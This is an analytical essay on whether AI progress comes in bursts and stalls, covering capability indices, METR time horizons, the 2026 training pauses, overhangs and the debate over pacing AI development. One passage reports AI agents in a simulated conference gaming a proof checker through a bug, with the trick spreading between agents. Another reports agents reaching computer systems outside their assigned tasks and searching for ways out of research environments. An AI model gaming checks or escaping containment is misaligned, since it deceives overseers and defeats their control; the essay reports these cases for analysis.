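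Patel describes a case where measurement misleads in *Terence Tao*, his interview with the mathematician. Copernicus's model of the solar system made worse predictions than the Earth-centred model it eventually replaced. People kept working on it because of judgement that nobody can yet describe well enough to turn into a training signal. Another of his interviews, *Michael Nielsen*, includes an example where the evidence took even longer to arrive. Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun, but astronomers did not measure the resulting shift in the stars' positions until 1838.

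Tests of AI methods take only days or months, but a new method can still start out worse than a mature one. Suppose the old method scores 80 and gains 2 points a month, while the new one scores 60 and gains 10. The new method will overtake the old one after two and a half months, but an agent that always keeps the method with the highest current score will discard the new one before then.

### What if the scores stop working?

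Even a good measure may stop being useful once powerful AI systems optimize for it. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. Models reach the top of a benchmark before people can build the next one, or they score well without doing the task.

AI agents also cheat in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference where AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread to other agents, though some tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

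Developers can usually repair a particular bug, so each such failure should cause only a short delay. A more lasting problem would arise once AI surpasses people at most tasks, because there would be no human answers to compare its work with. AI might write harder tests automatically, but Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows how to make a practical set of tests for general superhuman intelligence. The alternative is an open-ended goal, such as making scientific discoveries. Success would then be meaningful but rare, so feedback would come slowly.

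A bad measure can also hide a stall. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could look convincing and still contain serious mistakes that neither people nor AI notice. Researchers would then wrongly believe they had made the next model safe. In capability research, the same kind of mistake would look like a burst of progress until somebody noticed the models were no better at real work. Researchers would then have to redo some of the research.

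### New concepts and new paradigms

Genewein and colleagues describe a deeper possible limit, the "abstraction barrier", based on a hypothesis by their co-author Alexander Lerchner. Today's AI learns mostly from human writing, which already contains concepts such as force and causality. It might therefore be very good at combining human concepts but unable to form fundamentally new ones.

They ask what a modern AI system could do if it had learned only from science before Newton, and think it very unlikely it could work out general relativity. Patel suggests almost the same experiment as a way to measure progress, using a model that has seen only texts from before 1700. Anyone could check whether the model had succeeded, but if every model failed completely, the test wouldn't show which had come closest, so it would be a poor guide for improving them.

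If the barrier is real, more training on human text won't remove it. AI would have to form concepts from raw observations and test them through physical experiments, at the speed those experiments allow. The abilities of a single AI system could then plateau, although Genewein and colleagues think large groups of systems might still get much further.

So far this is only a hypothesis. The experiment is hard to do because far too little text survives from before Newton to train a modern model. AI progress may not need concepts of this kind, because Patel notes that the past decade and a half of deep learning required little new theory.

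Research depends on judging which ideas deserve a large experiment, and AI may do this badly. Genewein and colleagues expect new paradigms, such as completely different network designs, to emerge when improvements to the current approach run out. There would then be many untested ideas and few results to help choose between them.

More labour wouldn't necessarily help with this. Suppose agents produce 10,000 ideas, of which ten are good, and a company can afford 100 large experiments. Its screening passes nine of the good ideas, but also about 500 (5%) of the bad ones. If the company tests 100 of the ideas that pass, chosen at random, it will find about two good ones. With ten times as many agents and ideas, it would still find about two. If better judgement cut the share of bad ideas that pass to 0.5%, only about 59 of the original 10,000 ideas would be left to test, and the company would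 find the nine good ones among them.

To teach AI such judgement, Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict whether a method will work before anybody tests it. This might work well for small improvements, because companies have records of many past experiments, but new paradigms are rare and offer few examples to learn from. Poor judgement about routine experiments might therefore stall progress for months, while choosing a new paradigm could remain difficult for much longer.

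### Do more agents make up for weaker ones?

AI companies can run many agents at once, but the futurist Ramez Naam argues in a 2026 guest post on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion that this mostly makes research faster and helps much less with harder problems. According to Naam, the clearest experiments with larger teams show that each tenfold increase in the number of agents adds at best a constant amount of ability, and often less.

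Probability explains part of this. If one agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 100 independent agents have a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and 500 have a 99% chance. But if each agent's chance is one in a million, even 10,000 agents have only about a 1% chance. Somebody also has to pick out the right answer from the wrong ones, which is easy when the answers are formal proofs but difficult when they are research papers.

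Naam contrasts these results with models of explosive progress in which doubling the number of AI researchers at least doubles the pace of discovery. However, his results describe how hard a problem a group can solve, not how quickly it makes discoveries. AI research includes thousands of small improvements that agents can work on separately, so a company might benefit greatly from more agents even if none of them could solve a harder problem than before. Naam's argument is stronger if progress depends on conceptual breakthroughs, as he expects it will.

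Around 10,000 agents worked on the prize problem that Patel mentions. Their work shows that large groups can achieve something remarkable, but without a comparison run, nobody can say how many agents were needed. Agents may also contribute more by sharing what they learn than by working alone. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in one run, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. They call this result suggestive because they ran each version only once.

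Naam admits there is less data than he would like and that agents may become better at working together. Smith also wonders how much the question matters while the underlying models improve so quickly. If groups of agents stop improving but each new model is better, any stall would last only until the next model arrives.

### Can output rise while progress slows?

More activity does not necessarily mean more progress. Naam notes that OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as much AI-processed text per person but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Narayanan argues more broadly that scientific output can rise while progress slows.

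This can happen because people have limited time to find and check good work. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 100 of them important, and its researchers can read 500 carefully. If they choose at random, they will find about 50 important papers. If AI then raises the total to 5,000 papers, 200 of them important, researchers who still read 500 will find only about 20, fewer than half as many as before, even though the field has produced twice as many.

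Peer review is better than choosing papers at random, but it isn't very reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again. Suitable reviewers have become harder to find as submissions have grown, and AI makes it easy to write even more papers.

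AI companies are less exposed to this because they can test directly whether a new method improves their models, but they still have to decide which results to trust and which to pursue at scale. A glut of mediocre research would cause only a short stall if AI learns to make those decisions well, but the glut will get worse if AI only gets faster at producing papers.

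## What happens when developers pause on purpose?

Developers can also cause a stall by stopping work they could have continued. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2026, mostly after AI agents gained access to computer systems outside their assigned tasks.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. Smaller training runs and other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

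OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. Six days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes as the product of OpenAI's largest training run so far. The restarted run was for future versions of Astra, so any effect of the pause on capability would appear only in later models.

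Anthropic also stopped some work that summer. Its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's next pause, in September, was broader, covering both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. OpenAI resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research environments and fixed the flaws they found. It also barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns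 (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*).

The last pause was also the longest. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

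Anthropic's written policy gave no basis for predicting this. Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but it rolled back that commitment in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes.

### Pauses that slow progress and pauses that hide it

A company can stop releasing models, stop using them internally or stop training them. From outside, all three can look like a stall.

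Withholding a release mostly hides progress. Suppose a company finishes a new model every three months, each 4 points better than the last on some capability index, but does not release one of them. The public sees no improvement for six months and then a jump of 8 points, although the company's models improved steadily. The company loses some revenue, which might slow it down later, but its researchers can still use the unreleased model.

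Stopping internal use slows research by an amount that depends on how much AI was helping. If AI makes overall progress 1.4 times as fast, which is close to the estimate for Anthropic based on Greenblatt's rule of thumb, an 11-day ban sets research back about three days. The delay would be shorter if researchers could go back to an older model. If AI made progress ten times as fast, the same ban would set research back almost ten days. Restrictions on internal use will therefore cause longer delays as AI takes over more of the research.

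Stopping training slows capability most directly, but each of the 2026 pauses stopped only some of the training. OpenAI kept doing smaller runs in August. Anthropic delayed pretraining, which still lets a company improve its existing models through reinforcement learning. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was a real pause, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend its compute on later stages. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public claim if it were false.

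Halting external evaluations, as Anthropic did, can delay a model's release and leaves everyone knowing less about what the model can do, but it doesn't make the model less capable.

Even a complete stop of two to six weeks would be hard to see in capability scores. At 15 ECI points a year, a two-week stop would mean about 0.6 points of lost progress, and a six-week stop about 1.7. The 90% interval around the original GPT-4's score was more than 9 points wide.

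The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has tried to estimate how these measures affect when more powerful AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's results for Anthropic's delay and for a "waiting period", during which a company may not use a new frontier model for research that improves later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period. Amodei has proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days at first.

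| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

By contrast, in the group's model, a six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days if research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

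The small effect makes sense if the delayed run benefits from six more weeks of research and construction. If algorithms and computing capacity keep growing at their usual rates, a run that starts six weeks late can use about 30% more effective compute and so produce a better model.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Research always uses AI that is some weeks out of date, and the loss grows as research depends more on AI. In the table, the delay is roughly one waiting period at the first milestone and nearly two at the second. These are medians of very wide distributions, and the 60–90-day figures generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to a model.

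Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay because he is comparing it with the gaps between US companies, which are rarely more than a few months. Anthropic could lose a good part of its lead over a competitor in that time, even if powerful AI arrives almost as soon as it would have without the pause. If only one developer pauses, the frontier may not stall at all.

### Could a pause be followed by a burst?

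Some inputs to AI progress can keep accumulating during a pause. Researchers think of new methods, factories make more chips, and contractors finish data centres. An overhang is the capability that a developer could gain quickly once it starts using what has accumulated. If the overhang is large, a pause may only delay progress and then make it faster.

Suppose a capability score starts at 100 and normally rises by 1 point a month, but stops rising during a three-month pause. Suppose also that any catch-up happens in the three months after the pause.

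| | No pause | Full catch-up | Half catch-up | No catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Month 3, end of pause | 103 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Month 6 | 106 | 106 | 104.5 | 103 |
| Month 12 | 112 | 112 | 110.5 | 109 |
| Points per month, months 4–6 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Lasting delay | – | none | 1.5 months | 3 months |

If developers fully catch up after the pause, capability grows at twice its normal rate while they do so, and nobody gains any time in the long run. If they don't catch up at all, progress stalls without a later burst, and every later model is three months late.

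Research can partly catch up after a pause even if researchers store up no ideas during it, for the same reason that growth rebounds after a temporary bottleneck. If research effort normally triples every year, and the company keeps hiring people and installing chips during a complete three-month pause, efficiency grows 1.32 times as fast as normal when work resumes. After a year, the delay has shrunk from three months to just under one month.

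Research can make up the time lost to a pause only if something other than AI's own progress, such as a growing supply of chips, adds to research effort in the meantime. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, nothing would grow during the pause, so research would resume exactly where it had stopped and a three-month pause would leave it permanently three months behind. Automation could therefore make the delay from a pause more lasting, provided that the pause also stops new chips from going into service or that chips no longer matter much.

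Catch-up can also fail because a company can't save computing time for later. Chips that stand idle for three months don't run faster afterwards, so full catch-up requires extra chips or better methods. If experiments stop along with training, researchers accumulate only untested ideas and then have to wait for compute to test them.

A company will have fewer new methods ready when training resumes if it moves researchers from capability work to safety work in the meantime, as another commenter on StanislavKrym's post says Anthropic is doing.

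Safeguards can also slow research permanently. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses an additional 20% or so of the inference compute it monitors. With a fixed compute budget, the company can therefore do about 83% as much monitored work as before. It also admits to "great cost and delays to frontier research" from meeting its new security standards. However, its smaller experiments continued for most of August, which would have allowed it to catch up on some of what it had missed.

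A continuous speed limit would lower growth without producing a burst, because it has no end date that releases everything at once. But a government could lift the limit suddenly, for instance after an election or when a rival country catches up, and companies would then have years of unused ideas and hardware to exploit. The risk of such an overhang is a reason to prefer limits that loosen gradually.

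### Would slowing down buy enough time?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for slowing AI development to give safety work time to keep up. He believes AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks of capable agents, but that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. In his view, if a slowdown gave researchers an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, they could use it to greatly reduce the danger. The essay also links to an employees' letter on pacing the frontier.

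Amodei doesn't want training to stop. His plan starts with independent evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access and could check whether a claimed pause is real. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with countries such as China.

Leaders of other companies supported the idea. On the day of Amodei's November announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

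President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei does want to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China during any slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He sees this as a condition for slowing down safely, but it gives the Chinese government less reason to join.

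Noah Smith raises a different objection on Noahpinion. He argues that if an intelligence explosion is possible, halving the pace of progress would only delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He thinks only a complete halt would prevent it, and that a halt is impossible because AI offers such large economic and military advantages. He also expects safety research to fall behind immediately once an explosion begins.

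Smith and Amodei roughly agree on how much time a slowdown would add. Halving the pace doubles the time left, so if two years remain, a slowdown adds two more, which is what Amodei is asking for. They disagree about what researchers could do with those years. Smith allows that pacing might help if progress stays steady. Pacing is therefore more useful if the feedback from AI research remains too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, or if bottlenecks keep interrupting it.

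Lifland also thinks a year or two is too little, even with AI's help on safety research, but he draws the opposite conclusion from Smith's. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years, since the US lead over China is far shorter than that. If China refused, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects such a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can learn to build it safely as they go.

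## Has AI progress come in bursts and stalls so far?

The pauses of 2026 were too short to show up in capability scores, but some earlier changes of pace were much larger. Epoch AI publishes a table of the models that held the ECI record when they came out. Its September 2026 edition gives these growth rates:

| Period | Record models | Points gained | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.8 | 3 |
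| June to December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 | 12.7 | 26 |
| December 2024 to August 2025 | o1 to GPT-5 | 7.3 | 11 |
| August 2025 to June 2026 | GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | 12.5 | 15 |

Compared with the average of 11 points a year over the whole period, this looks like a stall, then a burst, then fairly steady growth. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year before Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points. The burst coincides with OpenAI's first reasoning models.

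But the pattern depends partly on which models divide the periods. If the second period ends with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 instead of with o1, its rate falls from 26 to 19, the third period's rate rises from 11 to 15, and most of the slowdown after o1 disappears. If the last period starts with GPT-5 Pro instead of GPT-5, which came out two months earlier, its rate rises from 15 to 18.

The scores are also uncertain. Given the 90% interval around GPT-4's score, growth in the first period could have been from zero to 7 points a year. Given the interval around o1's score, growth could have been 22 to 28 points a year in the second period and 10 to 14 in the third. So the burst in late 2024 is hard to attribute to noise, but the later changes of pace could easily be noise.

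Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an older edition of the index that goes back to 2021. It lists Google's GLaM, from December 2021, at 109.0 and GPT-4 at 125.8, which implies growth of about 13 points a year before the slow period. This suggests that progress in 2024 partly recovered an earlier pace. However, GLaM's interval runs from 89 to 116, so the earlier pace may have been as low as 8 points a year or as high as 29.

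Epoch AI calculates that growth sped up by 90% in April 2024, but such a figure can be sensitive to the starting date. In a simple comparison of endpoints, growth up to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 was about 8 points a year from GLaM, but only about 4 from GPT-3.5, which came three months later. From GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, growth was about 17 points a year, so progress became about two or four times as fast, depending on the starting model.

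### One change of pace or several?

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI avoided hand-picked endpoints by fitting eight curves to each of its four measures. The curves included a straight line, a line that may bend once, an exponential, and a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a definite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early models and recorded its error in predicting models from the next six months. They then added one more model to the early group and repeated the test.

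They also tried four ways of choosing the data, and the broad conclusions held in all four. One used only models that set a record, another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other two used a value for every day. In one of the daily versions, they drew straight lines between records so that frequent releases would not be mistaken for fast progress.

On the three measures that sped up, the best predictor was a pair of trend lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. In Epoch AI's September update, reasoning models gain 14 points a year and other models gain 6. When OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the other models' pace.

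Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the data do not show whether the pace changed once or has kept rising. The comparison is even less informative about repeated bursts and stalls, because none of the eight curves can speed up, slow down and speed up again. Adding curves with more bends might not help much, because there are only 23 record-setting models across the two lines, and a curve with several bends could fit their scatter closely without predicting anything.

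Models released after the fit are a better test of the trend. The reasoning line, fitted to models up to June 2026, predicts a typical record of 165.3 on 3 September. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that day, and Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives its score as 166. Scores move by about a point between editions of the index, so Astra's score matches the prediction.

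### Does the time horizon show the same thing?

METR's time horizon has also grown faster recently, but how much faster depends on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Epoch AI estimates a 40% acceleration on this measure in October 2024, which is smaller and later than the acceleration on the ECI.

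Individual models in METR's January table seem to show a burst followed by a stall. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 minutes, GPT-5 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 320 minutes. The last column below shows what would happen if GPT-5's true horizon were 160 minutes, a quarter lower than METR's estimate.

| Period | Doubling time | Doubling time if GPT-5's horizon were 160 minutes |
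|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (March 2023 to February 2025) | 174 days | 174 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 (February to August 2025) | 89 days | 116 days |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 (August to November 2025) | 188 days | 109 days |

An error of that size in a single model's estimate would be enough to create the whole burst and stall of 2025. Errors of that size are realistic. GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes on METR's older set of tasks, so changing the tasks alone raised the estimate by more than half. In March 2026, METR corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

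A 20% correction matters more over short periods than long ones. It hardly changes the trend from 2019 to early 2026, because the horizon doubled many times in that period, but it can make an ordinary gain between two models released three months apart look like a slowdown.

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* compares two trends, with doubling times of seven months since 2019 and four months since 2024. It projects that AI will do a month of software work (167 hours) with a 50% success rate by the end of 2029 on the slower trend and by the end of 2027 on the faster one. Requiring an 80% success rate delays this by about a year on the slower trend but only by a few months on the faster one.

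Since the spring of 2026, the best models have been at or beyond METR's 16-hour measurement limit, so a sudden doubling of the pace of progress and a complete stop could both appear as "at least 16 hours". The 80% horizon is shorter, so it should stay within the range of METR's tasks for longer.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects to the measure itself, arguing that tests that a computer can score leave out much of the messiness of real work. He writes that the length of task AI could do inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If he is right, a burst of progress on METR's tasks need not mean a burst in useful research. But a few months of data from one company can't show whether AI's progress on real work follows a slower trend or only stalled briefly.

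### What happened to the pretraining wall?

In November 2024, several news reports suggested that AI progress was running into a limit. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever, who had been one of the strongest believers in larger training runs, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Sam Altman replied on social media that "there is no wall".

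This could have been the start of a plateau if pretraining had been the only way to improve a model, but OpenAI had released its first reasoning models two months before the reports. By December, o1 had an ECI score of 142.7. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it scored 137.6, about five points lower than o1 had two months earlier.

Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds it ironic that people said AI had hit a wall just as the faster trend was beginning. The timing is even odder for models without reasoning, whose slow period had mostly passed by the time the press reported it. These models gained about 3 points a year in the 15 months up to June 2024 and 11 a year from then until GPT-4.5, which was 2 points above Epoch AI's line for models of its kind.

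That doesn't prove Sutskever wrong. He was talking about the returns to larger pretraining runs, and even if those have fallen, developers can raise a model's score through better data and more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that the distinction between reasoning and other models isn't perfectly clear, and that several changes arrived within a few months of each other. The ECI can't separate the effects of those changes.

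The episode is a good example of a bottleneck that did not cause a stall when people expected one, because developers had found another way forward before the old one stopped working. It is much weaker evidence that developers will always find a new method in time. The earlier slow year shows what a gap between methods might look like, although nobody has shown that pretraining caused the slowdown.

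### Did Mythos start another burst?

Todd wrote his review in the spring of 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The model came two months after Claude Opus 4.6, which had come less than three months after Opus 4.5. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which probably contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch AI's version, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. But outside estimates put it at around 161 on Epoch AI's version, close to the existing trend.

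These results probably don't contradict each other. A commenter on Todd's post pointed out that the outside estimate just converted Anthropic's numbers to Epoch AI's scale. Mythos was a large step for Anthropic but a smaller one for the frontier, because OpenAI's models were already ahead of Anthropic's.

Todd considers four explanations:

- Mythos was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up.
- Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusually large amount.
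- AI had learned general skills, such as correcting its own mistakes, that carry over to much longer tasks.
- AI was making Anthropic's researchers so productive that the company could improve its models three times as fast.

He finds the first two most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. If training compute also rose fivefold, the increase would equal about 16 months of growth in the world's AI computing capacity, which has been growing 3.3-fold a year. Anthropic could not repeat such an increase every few months, so the burst would bring forward progress that would otherwise have come later.

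The fourth explanation would require AI to have had a much larger effect than Todd thinks it did. He accepts Greenblatt's estimate of the productivity gain at Anthropic, which he thinks would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

Todd proposed testing whether a burst had begun by watching where the next one or two large models fell on the ECI. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, was 1.6 points above the line that Epoch AI later fitted, and Claude Fable 5, released in June, was 0.5 above it. No model beat Fable 5 until GPT-6 Astra in September. By this test, there was no new burst among public models. Todd also wanted to see whether Mythos could do six-hour tasks 80% of the time. He guessed that its 50% horizon was 40 hours, but METR couldn't have confirmed this because, by his account, METR's longest task takes 30 hours.

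Revenue growth also seemed to accelerate. According to Todd, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Some of this acceleration comes from adding together companies that grow at different rates. Suppose one company has revenue of 9 that triples every year, and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue goes from 10 to 37, then 181, then 1,243. Combined growth rises from 3.7-fold to 4.9-fold and then 6.9-fold, although each company's growth rate stays the same.

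The same thing can happen to the capability frontier when a faster company takes the lead. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that each company sped up once, with OpenAI's pace doubling in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic's change might just be the result of large-scale reinforcement learning reaching it a year later than OpenAI, and AI need not have sped up research to explain it.

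Epoch AI's table partly supports this. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus, in February 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, and by 22 points a year from then to Fable 5. But within the first period, it rose by 15 points in the year up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, and then at a rate of only 9 points a year for seven months. Anthropic's progress therefore comes closer to bursts and stalls than the frontier's does, as one would expect when several companies take turns setting records.

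Public releases may also hide a later change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but says the internal models in METR's inquiry at Anthropic no longer fit that explanation.

### How tests can create bursts and stalls

Benchmarks usually become too easy within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, and their scores often rise sharply before that happens. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% and Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The two models are 12.5 points apart on the ECI. If scores follow the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses, another 12.5 ECI points would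 raise the FrontierMath score from 88% to over 99%. Steady progress of 14 ECI points a year would therefore look like a burst of more than 75 percentage points in 11 months, followed by a stall with a gain of about 12 percentage points over the next 11 months.

A strict scoring rule can also make gradual improvement look sudden. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which models did no better than chance below a certain size and much better above it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If an answer has ten digits and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. At 90% per digit this rises to 35%, and at 99% to 90%. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit on arithmetic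 problems, the improvement was gradual.

But a threshold in the scoring can also reflect a threshold in the work. One serious bug may make an experiment worthless, however well the agent did everything else. If research needs ten steps in a row to go right, gradual improvement at each step can make an AI system useful quite suddenly. Research output would then really jump, even though the underlying skill had grown smoothly.

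How fast AI seems to be progressing also depends on which skills a test covers. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the ECI in September but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Both versions may also be poor guides to how useful a model would be to an employer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

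Recalculating an index can make a small stall appear or vanish. In the older edition, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in December, well short of the record. In the September 2026 edition, they score 153.1 and 153.3, which puts GPT-5.2 slightly ahead. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a further change, meant to improve estimates of uncertainty. Anyone who combines scores from different editions may mistake a change in method for a change in progress.

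Release dates are another problem, because the public record does not change between launches even while researchers are making progress. In mid-November 2025, the best public score was 3.7 points below Epoch AI's line, equivalent to about three months of progress. Gemini 3 Pro then made up most of the difference in one day.

### Were the AI winters stalls?

AI has also had periods of reduced funding and interest, known as "AI winters". Historians usually date the first to about 1974 to 1980. A 1966 report had criticised the slow progress of machine translation in the United States, and in 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI had not delivered what its researchers promised. A second winter began in 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed and companies found that expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) were expensive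 to maintain.

Both winters lasted for years before ending. The term "winter" describes AI's funding and reputation in those years better than its capabilities, which nobody measured with anything like the ECI. Progress in chess was easy to measure, and it continued through the second winter. The computer Deep Thought beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, and its successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion in 1997.

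Neural networks took longer to succeed. Researchers popularised backpropagation, the method still used to train them, in 1986, but a neural network didn't win the main image recognition contest by a wide margin until 2012. The winners needed far more data and faster chips than anybody had in the 1980s. This is perhaps the clearest case in AI of a good idea being held up by a missing input. Such a delay can last decades if the input comes from outside the field and nobody is spending heavily to supply it. Companies now spend heavily on chips, so a similar delay would probably be shorter today.

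Other technologies have sometimes improved in sudden jumps. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps in 37 technological trends (*Discontinuous progress in history: an update*, 2020). It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. It found ten robust jumps of more than 100 years and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. The large ones included the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, and a material that became superconducting at a much higher temperature than any before it.

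These figures show that large jumps happen, but not how likely one is in a typical technology, because the researchers often chose a trend after somebody had suggested that it contained a jump. AI Impacts also didn't look for stalls, so its survey provides little evidence about how often progress stops and recovers. By AI Impacts' measure, the jump when reasoning models arrived was small. The trend line for these models started 4.7 ECI points above the old one, which is about nine months of earlier progress, though it then rose more than twice as steeply.

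### How large a stall could go unnoticed?

Every record-setting model since September 2024 has been within about 2.2 points of the line that Epoch AI fitted to those models. At 14 points a year, that is roughly eight weeks of progress. Fairly large changes of pace could produce the same result, so it doesn't show that progress has been almost perfectly steady.

Suppose growth alternates between 21 points a year for six months and 7 points a year for the next six. Capability would gain 3.5 points on a steady trend of 14 points a year in each fast period and lose them in each slow one, so it would never be more than 1.75 points from a straight line through the middle of the swings. Growth could therefore be three times as fast in bursts as in stalls, and the records would still be as close to a straight line as they are now. If each phase lasted a year, capability would move up to 3.5 points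 from the line in either direction, which is farther than any record model has been so far.

A single stall is also hard to spot early. In mid-2026, Epoch AI's 90% range for the next record model extends about 3 points below its trend line. Progress would have to stop for more than two and a half months, or run at half speed for about five, before it fell that far behind. The next major release could then close the gap before anyone noticed the stall.

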